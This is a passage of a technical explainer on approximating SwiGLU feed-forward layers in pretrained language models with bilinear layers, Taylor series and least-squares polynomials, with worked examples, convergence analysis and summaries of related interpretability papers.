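# Bilinear and Polynomial Approximations of SwiGLU Layers in Pretrained Language Models

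## What is a SwiGLU layer, and what makes a bilinear one easier to analyse?

A SwiGLU layer is the feed-forward component of most current open-weight language models. It multiplies two linear functions of its input after applying a smooth nonlinear function to one of them, which makes it hard to work out the layer's behaviour from its weights by algebra. A bilinear approximation replaces the nonlinear function with a straight line, and a polynomial approximation replaces it with a low-order polynomial. Either way, the layer becomes a tensor, a multi-dimensional array of fixed numbers, and the ordinary methods of linear algebra apply to it. Interest in these approximations comes mostly from mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to explain what a trained network computes in terms of its internal parts.

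### The layer and its three matrices

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector of numbers for each token. Every layer adds its output to that vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Attention layers move information between tokens, while feed-forward layers, also called MLPs, work on each token separately.

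The feed-forward layers hold most of the weights. *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral's report on a family of small models, describes an 8B model with 34 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 numbers and 14,336 hidden units in each feed-forward layer. Each of these layers has three matrices of 4,096 × 14,336 weights, which makes about 6 billion feed-forward weights in total.

The three matrices enter the SwiGLU formula as follows:

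y = D(SiLU(Gx) ⊙ Vx)

Here x is the vector for one token (after a rescaling explained further down), y is the layer's output, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gate matrix G and the up matrix V each turn x into a longer vector with one entry per hidden unit, or neuron. The down matrix D brings the product back to the size of the residual stream. Neuron a has a gate row g_a, an up row v_a and a down column d_a, and it contributes

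SiLU(g_a·x) (v_a·x) d_a

to the output. So the up row measures how far x points along one direction, the gate scales that measurement by an amount that depends on another direction, and the down column fixes the direction in which the result enters the residual stream. The number g_a·x is the gate input, written z from here on.

### SiLU, Swish and GELU

SiLU is the function z·sigmoid(z), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. SiLU is close to z for large positive z and close to 0 for large negative z, and it dips to about −0.28 in between.

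In *Searching for Activation Functions*, Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017) used an automated search over formulas to find a more general form, z·sigmoid(βz), which they named Swish. The parameter β sets how sharply the curve bends. At β = 1, Swish is SiLU, which Elfwing and colleagues had proposed for reinforcement learning. As β grows, Swish approaches ReLU, the older activation function max(z, 0). At β = 0, the sigmoid equals one half, so Swish is z/2, a straight line. Lowering β from 1 to 0 therefore changes a trained model's gate continuously from SiLU to a linear function.

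*Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced GELU, defined as zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The paper also gave the approximation z·sigmoid(1.702z), which is Swish with β = 1.702. Ramachandran and colleagues instead likened GELU to Swish with β = 1.4. The first value is more accurate, since by direct calculation the largest gap between the curves is about 0.02 for β = 1.702 and about 0.07 for β = 1.4.

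| Gate | Formula | Value at z = −2 | Value at z = 2 | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU (Swish, β = 1) | z·sigmoid(z) | −0.24 | 1.76 | Llama, Mistral, Qwen |
| GELU | zΦ(z) | −0.05 | 1.95 | Gemma |
| Swish, β = 1.702 | z·sigmoid(1.702z) | −0.06 | 1.94 | approximation of GELU |
| Swish, β = 0 | z/2 | −1 | 1 | bilinear layers |

Meta's first Llama models replaced ReLU with SwiGLU (*LLaMA*, 2023), following Google's earlier model PaLM. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) and Mistral's report also specify SwiGLU. It remains a default choice for new experiments. For example, the baseline models in *ArchSpace* (2026), built on the Qwen3.5 and OLMo3 designs, have dense SwiGLU blocks. Google's open models are the main exception. *Gemma* (2024) and *Gemma 2* (2024) both specify an approximated GELU gate, so the layer is called GeGLU. Both kinds of layer multiply a gate by an up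 projection, and *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) applies a single decomposition of that product to Qwen, Llama and Gemma-2.

### What the curve does to interactions

Because SiLU(z) is z times sigmoid(z), the activation of a SwiGLU neuron, before the down column, is exactly

sigmoid(g_a·x) · (g_a·x)(v_a·x).

Strike out the first factor and a product of two linear functions remains. All the difficulty sits in that factor.

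An invented example shows how SiLU makes the layer harder to analyse. Interpretability researchers usually assume that x is a sum of a few meaningful directions, or features, each present with some strength. Take three features f₁, f₂ and f₃, and a neuron whose gate row has inner products 1, 0 and −3 with them, while its up row has inner product 1 with f₂ and 0 with the others. When the input is f₂ alone, the gate input and the activation are both 0. Adding f₁ raises the activation to 0.73. If f₃ is also present, adding f₁ moves the gate input from −3 to −2 and lowers the activation from −0.14 to −0.24. The presence of f₃ has reversed the sign of the joint effect of f₁ and f₂. With z in place of SiLU(z), adding f₁ would raise the activation by exactly 1, with or without f₃.

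A fourth or fifth feature could shift the result again. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) describes the interactions that curved activations introduce as "typically of all orders". If the gate were a polynomial of degree n in z, the neuron's activation would contain products of at most n + 1 feature strengths, n from the gate and one from the up row. SiLU is not a polynomial of any degree, so the number of feature strengths in a product has no such limit. The paper identifies another obstacle in that the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which ties the analysis to individual neurons and prevents a free change to a more meaningful set of directions.

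Anyone can compute a SwiGLU layer's output for a given x. But the layer's weights don't provide a fixed table of how much each pair of features contributes to the output regardless of the rest of the input.

### The bilinear layer and its tensor

A bilinear layer is a gated layer with the curve removed:

y = D(Gx ⊙ Vx)

(A gate of z/2 gives the same thing up to a factor of one half, which D can absorb.) The layer is still nonlinear, since doubling x quadruples y. But the nonlinearity consists of multiplication and nothing else. Write h_a for the activation of neuron a. Then

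h_a = (g_a·x)(v_a·x)

= (xᵀg_a)(v_aᵀx)

= xᵀ(g_a v_aᵀ)x.

The matrix g_a v_aᵀ holds, in row i and column j, the fixed weight that the neuron puts on the product x_i x_j.

Part of this matrix is redundant, because x_i x_j and x_j x_i are the same number. Any square matrix splits into a symmetric part, equal to its own transpose, and an antisymmetric part A, for which Aᵀ = −A. A scalar equals its own transpose, so xᵀAx = xᵀAᵀx = −xᵀAx, and only zero equals its own negative. The antisymmetric part never contributes. What remains is

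S_a = ½(g_a v_aᵀ + v_a g_aᵀ).

For a neuron in two dimensions with g_a = (1, 0) and v_a = (0, 1), the activation is x₁x₂, and S_a has ½ in both off-diagonal entries. Swapping g_a and v_a doesn't change S_a, so the labels "gate" and "up" are interchangeable in a bilinear neuron. The same swap would change the output of a SwiGLU neuron.

To combine the neurons, pick an output direction u, for instance the one that raises the model's score for a particular next word. The layer's output along u is

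u·y = Σ_a (u·d_a) xᵀS_a x = xᵀQx, with Q = Σ_a (u·d_a) S_a.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, call Q an interaction matrix. It provides the table of feature interactions that a SwiGLU layer lacks. If the input contains features f_i and f_j with strengths s_i and s_j, the pair contributes 2 s_i s_j f_iᵀQf_j to the output along u, and feature f_i by itself contributes s_i² f_iᵀQf_i. Neither contribution depends on any other feature in the input. Because Q is symmetric, it also has real eigenvalues and perpendicular eigenvectors, which the main method for explaining bilinear layers relies on.

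Taking u to be each coordinate of the output in turn gives one interaction matrix per coordinate, and the stack of them is a third-order tensor, an array with three indices:

y_k = Σ_ij T_kij x_i x_j, where T_kij = Σ_a d_ak · ½(g_ai v_aj + v_ai g_aj).

*CP-MLPs* (2026) puts bilinear and SwiGLU blocks into a common tensor notation in which each neuron of a bilinear layer contributes the outer product of its down column, gate row and up row. A bilinear layer with the dimensions of the 8B Ministral model would have about 176 million weights, while its full tensor would have 4,096³, or nearly 69 billion, entries. Keeping the three matrices and computing Q for one direction at a time takes less memory, since each Q has about 17 million entries.

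Some layers add biases to the two projections, so the activation is (g_a·x + b_a)(v_a·x + c_a). Appending a 1 to the input turns the biases into weights. With x′ = [x, 1], g_a′ = [g_a, b_a] and v_a′ = [v_a, c_a], the activation is x′ᵀ(g_a′ v_a′ᵀ)x′, which has the same form as before, but the matrix has one more row and column. These hold the coefficients of the terms linear in x, and the corner entry where they meet holds the constant b_a c_a. An approximation to the gate that includes a constant also produces terms linear in x, which fit into the same row and column.

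Before the layer runs, RMSNorm divides the residual-stream vector by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) proposed it to reduce the computation needed by normalisation that also subtracts the mean. G and V can absorb the gains, but the divisor changes from token to token, so a bilinear layer is exactly quadratic in the normalised vector x and not in the residual stream.

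The Gemma 2 models also apply RMSNorm to the layer's output, so in these models u·y is not the amount that reaches the residual stream. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, a check that the separate contributions add up failed on Gemma-2, with a median relative error of 0.94, until the contributions were measured after the second normalisation.

### Where the proposal came from

Bilinear layers predate their use in interpretability. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, credits the idea to Dauphin and colleagues, who introduced gated linear units and suggested leaving out the activation, and through them to Mnih and Hinton's 2007 language models. To find a better feed-forward layer, Shazeer trained eight versions of the T5 encoder-decoder transformer that differed only in that layer. He cut the hidden units of the gated versions by a third so that all eight had the same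 number of parameters. On held-out text, the bilinear version reached a log-perplexity (lower is better) of 1.648, against 1.677 for ReLU and 1.636 for SwiGLU. He offered no explanation for the success of gating beyond "divine benevolence", and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood.

Bilinear layers have no activation function, but they had been found to perform nearly as well as SwiGLU layers. Following this finding, *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) proposed building language models with bilinear layers because people can analyse them. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues had written small attention-only transformers as sums of paths from input tokens to output scores, but they had no such expression for feed-forward layers. Sharkey extended this expansion to a one-layer transformer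 with a bilinear layer. The layer multiplies two copies of its input, each transformed by its own weight matrix, and the input is a token embedding plus the outputs of the attention heads. Multiplying out gives a term for the embedding with itself, two terms that mix the embedding with attention outputs (one for each order of the two weight matrices), and a sum over pairs of attention heads.

Sharkey also classified layers by how their input features interact. In a linear layer, features do not interact. In a bilinear layer, every output is a sum of pairwise interactions, which an analyst can study one at a time and add up. In a standard MLP with a curved activation, each feature's contribution depends on all the others together, and a sum of pairwise interactions cannot capture this. His argument concerns ungated layers, but the example with f₁, f₂ and f₃ shows that a SwiGLU gate causes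 the same problem.

Sharkey's larger hope, which he acknowledged was more speculative, was that researchers might understand how a layer builds its features from a smaller set of ingredients, even if there are too many features to list. Networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition, and the number might be exponentially large. The note contains no experiments, and Sharkey warned that the evidence that bilinear layers are competitive came from models of roughly 120 million parameters.

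His proposal was for models trained with bilinear layers from the start. The Llama, Mistral and Qwen models that people want to understand have curved gates, and nobody is going to retrain them just to make them easier to analyse. To apply bilinear analysis to these models, we need to know how close a trained SwiGLU layer is to a bilinear one on the inputs it receives, and whether tools made for bilinear layers give correct answers for a layer that is only approximately bilinear.

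## What does the layer become when its gate is replaced by a Taylor series?

Replacing SiLU with its Taylor series around zero turns a SwiGLU layer into a sum of polynomial layers, one for each term of the series. The first is the bilinear layer, and the later ones make up what a bilinear approximation leaves out. Adding the later layers one after another improves the approximation when gate inputs are small but makes it worse when they are large.

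### The series for SiLU and GELU

A function's Taylor series at zero is the polynomial, usually an endless one, that has the same value and the same derivatives there. For the sigmoid it begins

sigmoid(z) = 1/2 + z/4 − z³/48 + z⁵/480 − …

Only odd powers follow the constant, because sigmoid(z) − 1/2 is an odd function: reversing the sign of z reverses its sign and changes nothing else. Multiplying by z gives

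SiLU(z) = z/2 + z²/4 − z⁴/48 + z⁶/480 − …

GELU is zΦ(z), and Φ(z) − 1/2 is odd too, so its series contains the same powers:

GELU(z) = z/2 + (1/√(2π))(z² − z⁴/6 + z⁶/40 − …)

≈ z/2 + 0.399z² − 0.066z⁴ + 0.010z⁶ − …

The Taylor series for SiLU and GELU around zero both start with z/2. GELU's z² coefficient is about 60% larger than SiLU's, so GELU deviates from the line z/2 closer to zero. For Swish with parameter β, the series is z/2 + βz²/4 − β³z⁴/48 + …, which reduces to z/2 at β = 0.

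### One tensor for each degree

With the series in place of SiLU, neuron a contributes

[½(g_a·x) + ¼(g_a·x)² − (1/48)(g_a·x)⁴ + …] (v_a·x) d_a

to the output. Because of the up projection, a gate term of degree j yields a layer term of degree j + 1. The term z/2 gives the bilinear layer, of degree 2. The term z²/4 gives a cubic layer, in which the gate row enters twice and the up row once.

The three features f₁, f₂ and f₃ from the earlier example show what the cubic layer adds. The neuron's gate row had inner products 1, 0 and −3 with them, and its up row responded only to f₂. If the features have strengths s₁, s₂ and s₃, the gate input is s₁ − 3s₃ and the cubic term is

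¼(s₁ − 3s₃)² s₂ = ¼s₁²s₂ − (3/2)s₁s₂s₃ + (9/4)s₃²s₂.

Only the middle product lets f₃ alter the joint effect of f₁ and f₂. With f₂ and f₃ present at strength 1, adding f₁ changes the neuron's true activation by −0.10. For a bilinear neuron with gate z/2, the change is +0.5. Including the cubic term makes it −0.75, which has the right sign but is far too large in magnitude.

*CP-MLPs* states the general rule. Write c_j for the coefficient of zʲ in the gate's series. The layer's part of degree j + 1 then has the coefficient tensor

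T⁽ʲ⁺¹⁾ = c_j Σ_a d_a ⊗ g_a ⊗ … ⊗ g_a ⊗ v_a,

with j copies of g_a. Here ⊗ is the outer product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. As in the bilinear case, every input slot receives the same x, so only the average over all orderings of the input slots matters. The paper gives the name "polynomial signature" to the set of degrees that occur. For SwiGLU this set is 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the odd numbers. There is no term of degree 4 or 6, because after z/2 the series of SiLU has only even powers. GELU has the same signature.

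These tensors depend on each other because they are all built from the same rows and columns, and the activation function fixes the ratios between their coefficients. *CP-MLPs* gives a small example. A single neuron A·SiLU(s·x₁)·x₂ has coefficients As/2 on x₁x₂, As²/4 on x₁²x₂ and −As⁴/48 on x₁⁴x₂. Squaring the first, multiplying by the third and dividing by the cube of the second gives −1/3, whatever A and s are. For the function [SiLU(x₁) + SiLU(2x₁)]·x₂, the same calculation gives −51/125, so no single neuron can compute it, even though one neuron could produce its term at any one degree. An analyst who decomposes the quadratic and cubic tensors separately would miss this. They would also miss that the cubic part contains no new parameters once the weights behind the quadratic part are known neuron by neuron.

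### The exact size of the error

The error of the linear gate has a closed form that needs no series. Since

sigmoid(z) − ½ = ½(1 − e^(−z))/(1 + e^(−z)) = ½ tanh(z/2),

multiplying by z gives

SiLU(z) = z/2 + (z/2)·tanh(z/2).

For every z, SiLU(z) = z/2 + (z/2)tanh(z/2). The first term is the linear gate and the second is what that gate omits, so the error relative to the linear term is |tanh(z/2)|, or about 10% at z = 0.2, 46% at z = 1 and 91% at z = 3. For GELU, the relative error is 2Φ(|z|) − 1, or about 16% at z = 0.2 and 68% at z = 1.

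Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, the error in a neuron's activation is always smaller in magnitude than the bilinear activation, but it can still be large relative to the true activation. For positive z, the linear gate returns between half of the true value and all of it. For negative z, SiLU approaches zero while z/2 keeps falling, and at z = −3 the linear gate is more than ten times too large in magnitude. The bound also applies only to individual neurons. A layer's output sums contributions from thousands of neurons, and although these contributions partly cancel, their errors need not cancel in the same way.

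The identity also splits the whole layer exactly. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) compares a layer's outputs at x and −x. Negating x changes the sign of both the gate input z and the up projection v_a·x, so the product (z/2)(v_a·x) stays the same while z·tanh(z/2)·(v_a·x) changes sign. Half the sum of the two outputs is therefore exactly the bilinear layer with gate z/2, and half the difference is the remainder. The bilinear layer is thus the even part of the SwiGLU layer for every x, not just an approximation near zero. GELU and ReLU gates with the same weights would give the same even part, because each satisfies gate(z) − gate(−z) = z.

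That last equation also means that two SwiGLU neurons can exactly reproduce one bilinear neuron. If the second neuron has the opposite gate row and the opposite down column, the pair outputs z(v_a·x). *Transformers trained on proteins can learn to attend to Euclidean distance* (2025) proves the special case in which the gate and up rows coincide, where two units sum to exactly x². A layer of ungated SiLU neurons can only approximate the square. The construction in *Approximation with SiLU Networks* (2025) adds SiLU(a + x) and SiLU(a − x) and subtracts 2·SiLU(a), which cancels the odd powers and leaves an approximate square. It then has to shrink the input and enlarge the output to make the remaining higher powers negligible. At a = 0, multiplying the input by a small ε leaves an error of about ε²x⁴/12.

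*CP-MLPs* found the same contrast between degrees in small gated networks trained on Gaussian inputs with four coordinates. SwiGLU layers with two neurons learned x₁x₂ almost to machine precision, but no layer it tested reached that precision on x₁²x₂. A SiLU neuron that supplies the cubic term also adds quadratic and higher-degree terms, and a finite number of neurons cannot cancel them all. Both results concern what a SwiGLU layer can represent. Neither implies that a pretrained model's neurons come in opposite pairs, and a language model doesn't receive its inputs in pairs x and −x either.

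### Where more terms stop helping

Suppose a neuron has g = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and a down column that leaves the activation unchanged. Its gate input is x₁ and its up projection is x₂, so it outputs SiLU(x₁)·x₂. The table compares this output with the series cut off at successive degrees.

| Approximation | x = (1, 2) | x = (3, 2) | x = (−3, 2) | x = (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact SwiGLU neuron | 1.46 | 5.72 | −0.28 | 7.86 |
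| Bilinear term only | 1 | 3 | −3 | 4 |
| With the cubic term | 1.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 12 |
| With the term of degree 5 | 1.458 | 4.13 | −1.88 | 1.33 |
| With the term of degree 7 | 1.463 | 7.16 | 1.16 | 18.4 |

At a gate input of 1, the Taylor series converges almost immediately. At 3 and −3, it converges slowly, alternating above and below the true value as terms are added, and at −3 the approximation also alternates in sign. At 4, the series still alternates around the true value, but the error grows as terms are added.

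SiLU's Taylor series around zero converges only for |z| < π. A Taylor series converges in a disc that reaches to the function's nearest singularity, real or complex, and the sigmoid's denominator, 1 + e^(−z), is zero at z = ±πi. For large m, the term of degree 2m in SiLU's series is very close in size to 2(z/π)^(2m), which shrinks with m if |z| is below π and grows if it is above. The terms shrink slowly near the boundary. At z = 3, each is only about 9% smaller than the one before, and reaching 1% accuracy takes a gate polynomial of degree nearly 80.

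Φ has no singularities, so GELU's series converges for every z, but its terms can grow before they shrink. With the same neuron and a GELU gate, the exact output at x = (3, 2) is 5.99, while the successive approximations are 3, 10.2, −0.6, 14.0 and −1.6. A short truncation is therefore worse than SiLU's. A common substitute for GELU from Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper, (z/2)(1 + tanh(√(2/π)(z + 0.044715z³))), is nearly indistinguishable from exact GELU on real inputs. However, it has singularities about 2.83 from zero, closer than SiLU's, so its series does not converge for every z.

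Convergence concerns the infinite series, but an analyst will use only one or two terms. By direct calculation, adding z²/4 to the linear gate reduces the error for |z| below about 3.8 and increases it beyond. Adding −z⁴/48 as well reduces the error further only for |z| below about 3.2. Far outside these limits the error is large, because SiLU grows no faster than z, whereas a truncated series grows like its highest power. At z = 10, SiLU is almost exactly 10, but the linear gate gives 5, the quadratic one 30 and the quartic one −178. A few tokens with extreme gate inputs could therefore make the average error of a higher-order Taylor approximation large, even if it is very accurate on all the others. Fitting a polynomial by least squares to the gate inputs that actually occur, as *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) does, spreads the error over the whole range.

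### Three slopes

SiLU is nearly straight far from zero as well. A neuron's gate has a slope of about 1/2 near zero, about 1 for large positive inputs and about 0 for large negative ones. (The slope overshoots slightly on the way up, reaching 1.10 near z = 2.4.)

The outer two regimes together make up ReLU. The gap between SiLU and ReLU is |z|·sigmoid(−|z|), which is the same at z and −z, so its maximum is 0.28, the depth of SiLU's dip below zero. This gap falls to 0.03 by |z| = 5, whereas the gap between SiLU and z/2 grows without limit as |z| increases.

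A neuron's regime depends on the scale of its gate inputs, which would be tiny in an unmodified SwiGLU layer in the transformer that *nGPT* (2024) proposes. All vectors in this transformer have unit length, so each gate input is a cosine, with a typical size of 0.8/√n for random vectors of n numbers. For n = 4,096 that is about 0.012. At that size, the linear gate is wrong by only 0.6% according to the tanh formula, so the layer would start out almost perfectly bilinear. To correct this, *nGPT* multiplies the gate inputs by √n so that the model benefits from the gate's nonlinearity.

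In ordinary models, x never comes near 0, because RMSNorm fixes its length, before the learned gains, at √n, which is 64 for a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. The product g_a·x can still be near zero for neurons whose gate rows are short or nearly perpendicular to the input. The accuracy of the series' first term therefore depends on the neuron and the token, and only measurements on a trained layer can determine it.

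If every neuron in a bilinear layer has the gate sz with the same slope s, the layer's interaction matrix Q becomes sQ. The eigenvalues scale by s and the eigenvectors do not change, so an analyst who uses z in place of z/2 finds the same directions in the same order.

Unequal slopes are another matter, since neuron a then enters the sum with its own factor s_a:

Q = Σ_a s_a (u·d_a) S_a.

Suppose two neurons both have u·d_a = 1. The first has g = v = (1, 0), so its activation is SiLU(x₁)·x₁. The second has g = (0, 1) and v = (1, 0), so its activation is SiLU(x₂)·x₁. When both gate inputs are large and positive, Q is [[1, ½], [½, 0]]. Its eigenvalues are 1.21 and −0.21, and its leading eigenvector lies 22.5° from the first axis. When both gate inputs are near zero, the eigenvalues are half as large and the angle is the same. But at x = (5, −5), the first gate is open and the second is closed,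 so only the first neuron's matrix remains and the leading eigenvector lies along the first axis. This matrix gives an output of 25, close to the exact value of 24.7. Applying the linear gate z/2 to both neurons gives 0.

*CP-MLPs* gives the corresponding matrix for ReLU gates, where each s_a is 0 or 1. For each pattern of open and closed neurons, the layer is exactly bilinear and has its own matrix. A SwiGLU layer behaves nearly the same way when most of its gate inputs are large in magnitude. It is then close to a different bilinear layer for each pattern, and a single Q could miss the structure of all of them even if its average error looks acceptable.

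### Expanding around another point

If a neuron's gate inputs cluster around some value z₀ other than zero, the natural step is to expand there. To first order, SiLU(z) becomes α + βz, where β is the slope at z₀ (not Swish's parameter) and α = −z₀²·sigmoid(z₀)·(1 − sigmoid(z₀)). The neuron's activation becomes

α(v_a·x) + β(g_a·x)(v_a·x),

a bilinear term with its own slope plus a term linear in x, which fits into the extra row and column that biases already require. For the worked neuron and z₀ = 3, β is 1.09 and α is −0.41. The approximation is now exact at x = (3, 2) and gives 1.36 at (1, 2), where the true value is 1.46. The cost appears at (−3, 2), where it gives −7.3 in place of −0.28.

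Shifting the expansion point to z₀ also moves the disc of convergence. The nearest singularities stay at ±πi, so the radius becomes √(z₀² + π²). For z₀ = 3, the radius is about 4.3, and the series converges for gate inputs between about −1.3 and 7.3.

Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2024) tried shifted expansions on pretrained models in *Taylor Unswift*. They wanted developers to be able to release a model's Taylor coefficients instead of its weights, so that others could run the model slowly but not fine-tune or copy it. For each hidden unit, they set z₀ to the midpoint between the smallest and largest values on a large text sample. They applied the expansions to 10,000 of the 14,336 hidden units in each layer of Llama-3-8B and 8,000 of 14,336 in Mistral-7B, and measured accuracy on four question-answering benchmarks.

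| Model | Original | Order 0 | Order 2 | Order 4 | Order 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, average accuracy | 0.440 | 0.207 | 0.434 | 0.440 | 0.441 |
| Mistral-7B, average accuracy | 0.461 | 0.200 | 0.448 | 0.452 | 0.460 |

At order 0, each treated activation function is a constant. In a gated layer, that makes the neuron linear in x, and both models' accuracy drops to about chance. At order 2, where treated neurons would be cubic, accuracy recovers almost fully. This is encouraging for low-order polynomials with a separate centre for each neuron. But the comparison skips order 1, the only order that gives a bilinear layer, and multiple-choice accuracy is a coarse measure of how well a layer's output is preserved. The paper's equations also describe an ungated layer, although Llama and Mistral have gated ones.

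Wang and colleagues also claim that the series converges for every input, which is true for exact GELU but not for SiLU. If a neuron's gate inputs run from −2 to 10, the SiLU series is centered at the midpoint, 4, and has a radius of convergence of 5.1, so it diverges at both ends of the range. The good scores at orders 4 to 8 suggest, but do not directly show, that few of the inputs that matter for these benchmarks lie far outside the region of convergence.

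An even simpler approximation fixes the gate at its value for one token. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) does this for Llama 3.2, and similarly for Gemma 3. If x* is the input for that token, the layer becomes D(SiLU(Gx*) ⊙ Vx), which is linear in x and exact at x = x*. This is an order-0 expansion of the gate around g_a·x*. The resulting matrix differs for every token, so it explains single outputs but doesn't provide a fixed table of interactions. It also doesn't predict how the output responds to a small change in x, because that change also affects the gate.

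Someone who wants the interactions near x* can instead expand the whole layer to second order in x. Shi and Fu give the matrix of second derivatives. Along an output direction u, with z_a = g_a·x, it is

H(x) = Σ_a (u·d_a) [SiLU′(z_a)(g_a v_aᵀ + v_a g_aᵀ) + SiLU″(z_a)(v_a·x) g_a g_aᵀ].

At x = 0, the slope SiLU′ is 1/2 for every neuron and the second term vanishes, so H is twice the interaction matrix of the bilinear layer with gate z/2. Away from zero, each neuron's cross term has its own slope, as in the example with two neurons. H also gains a g_a g_aᵀ term, in which the gate direction interacts with itself, and the size of this term depends on the gate's curvature and the up projection. A linear gate cannot produce this term, even with the best possible slope for every neuron.

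### Tensor sizes and depth

Llama 2 7B has a residual stream of 4,096 numbers and 11,008 hidden units in each of its 32 feed-forward layers. The three matrices of one layer hold 3 × 4,096 × 11,008, or about 135 million, weights, which take up 0.27 GB at two bytes each. These weights and the coefficients of the gate's series specify the layer's polynomial terms at every degree. Storing the terms as full tensors would take far more space.

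| Degree in x | Entries in the full tensor | Storage at two bytes per entry |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ | 137 GB |
| 3 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 563 TB |
| 5 | 4.7 × 10²¹ | over 9 billion TB |

Symmetry reduces these figures by only a factor of 2 at degree 2, about 6 at degree 3 and about 120 at degree 5. Fixing an output direction u makes the bilinear case manageable but not the cubic one, because the cubic part along u still has as many entries as the entire bilinear tensor. A general cubic tensor also has no decomposition with all the convenient properties of a symmetric matrix's eigenvectors. Beyond degree 2, one has to work with the factors G, V and D directly or consider only a small set of input directions.

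Stacking layers multiplies their degrees. A second bilinear layer multiplies quadratic functions from the first together, so its output has degree 4. The residual stream also carries lower-degree terms, but they don't reduce the highest degree. After 32 bilinear layers that degree is 2³², or about 4.3 billion, and after 32 cubic layers it is 3³², or about 2 × 10¹⁵. These counts leave out attention and treat RMSNorm's scaling factor as constant. In a real model, both add functions that are not polynomials.

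Even two bilinear layers make a long expression when written out. Expanding the second layer in terms of the first gives a product for every pair of first-layer neurons. At Llama 2 7B's width, that is about 61 million products, each with four linear factors.

Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues (2021) saw the same growth in *NN2Poly* when they converted small ungated networks for tabular data into polynomials. A Taylor expansion of order q at each layer multiplies the degree by q, so order 3 over four hidden layers gives degree 81. They found that the high-degree coefficients tended to be close to zero, and they discarded all terms above a chosen maximum degree. They also scaled the inputs to between −1 and 1 and trained the networks with the absolute weights into each hidden neuron constrained to sum to 1. With a suitable activation function, this keeps the input to every activation within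 the same range. In their demonstration, a constrained network stayed closer than an unconstrained one to the region where the expansion is accurate. Llama and Mistral were trained without such a constraint, so the size of their gate inputs has to be measured.

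## Which polynomial fits a gated layer best on average?

The polynomial with the smallest mean squared error depends on which inputs a layer receives, whereas a Taylor series depends only on a function's derivatives at one point. If the inputs are Gaussian, one can compute this polynomial from the weights without any samples. For a SwiGLU layer with Gaussian inputs of mean zero, the best quadratic is the bilinear layer from the Taylor series plus a linear map.

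A single gate is enough to show how far the two kinds of polynomial can differ. Suppose its inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. Direct calculation gives these errors:

| Approximation of SiLU | Formula | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor, degree 1 | z/2 | 2.00 |
| Least squares, degree 1 | 1.03 + z/2 | 0.93 |
| Taylor, degree 2 | z/2 + 0.25z² | 6.76 |
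| Least squares, degree 2 | 0.39 + z/2 + 0.071z² | 0.11 |

Adding z²/4 to the linear gate more than triples the error because that term grows far too fast at large gate inputs. The least-squares quadratic has a much smaller z² coefficient. It is off by 0.39 at z = 0, where the Taylor polynomial is exact. But at z = 6 it gives 5.96, close to the true 5.99, while the Taylor quadratic gives 12. When the gate inputs have a standard deviation of 1, the best quadratic is 0.03 + z/2 + 0.18z², and its coefficients approach the Taylor values as the standard deviation shrinks further.

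### Regression without samples

In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Nora Belrose and Alice Rigg derived least-squares polynomials for whole feed-forward layers, both gated and ungated. They assumed the input x is Gaussian with a known mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with that mean and covariance, so it adds the fewest further assumptions. Belrose and Rigg wanted features that reflect the model more than the data. With sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild activations from a few active directions, it is unclear whether the features come from the model or the data.

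Their method takes a trained layer as it stands, without the weight constraints that Morala and colleagues need for their Taylor conversion.

The linear case is ordinary regression. For an output y, the best affine approximation b·x + c has

b = Σ⁻¹ Cov(x, y) and c = E[y] − b·μ,

where E is the average over the input distribution. Normally one would estimate these quantities from samples. For a Gaussian input, one can calculate them instead.

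Start with an ungated neuron φ(z), where φ is any smooth activation function and z = g·x. The gate input z is a linear function of a Gaussian vector, so it is Gaussian too, with mean g·μ and variance gᵀΣg. The regression needs the covariance of φ(z) with each coordinate of x, and Stein's lemma supplies it. For jointly Gaussian variables Z and X,

Cov(φ(Z), X) = Cov(Z, X) · E[φ′(Z)].

The lemma follows from integration by parts. (The printed version in Belrose and Rigg's paper has E[φ(Z)X] on the left, which is right only when X has mean zero.) Since Cov(x, z) = Σg, the factor Σ⁻¹ in the regression formula cancels, which leaves

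b = E[φ′(z)] g.

The best linear approximation keeps the neuron's row g and replaces the activation function φ with a line whose slope is the average slope of φ over the neuron's inputs. A first-order Taylor expansion at zero instead uses the slope at zero for every neuron. If a GELU neuron's inputs have standard deviation 1, the average slope is 0.87 when their mean is 1 and 0.13 when their mean is −1. The Taylor slope is 0.5 in both cases.

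Belrose and Rigg list closed forms of the averages for ReLU and GELU. For other activation functions, including SiLU, they use Gauss–Hermite quadrature, which approximates a Gaussian average to high precision by a weighted sum of the function's values at a few points.

### The quadratic case and the master theorem

A quadratic function of x is linear in the coordinates x_i and all their products x_i x_j, so fitting one is still a linear regression, but on more variables.

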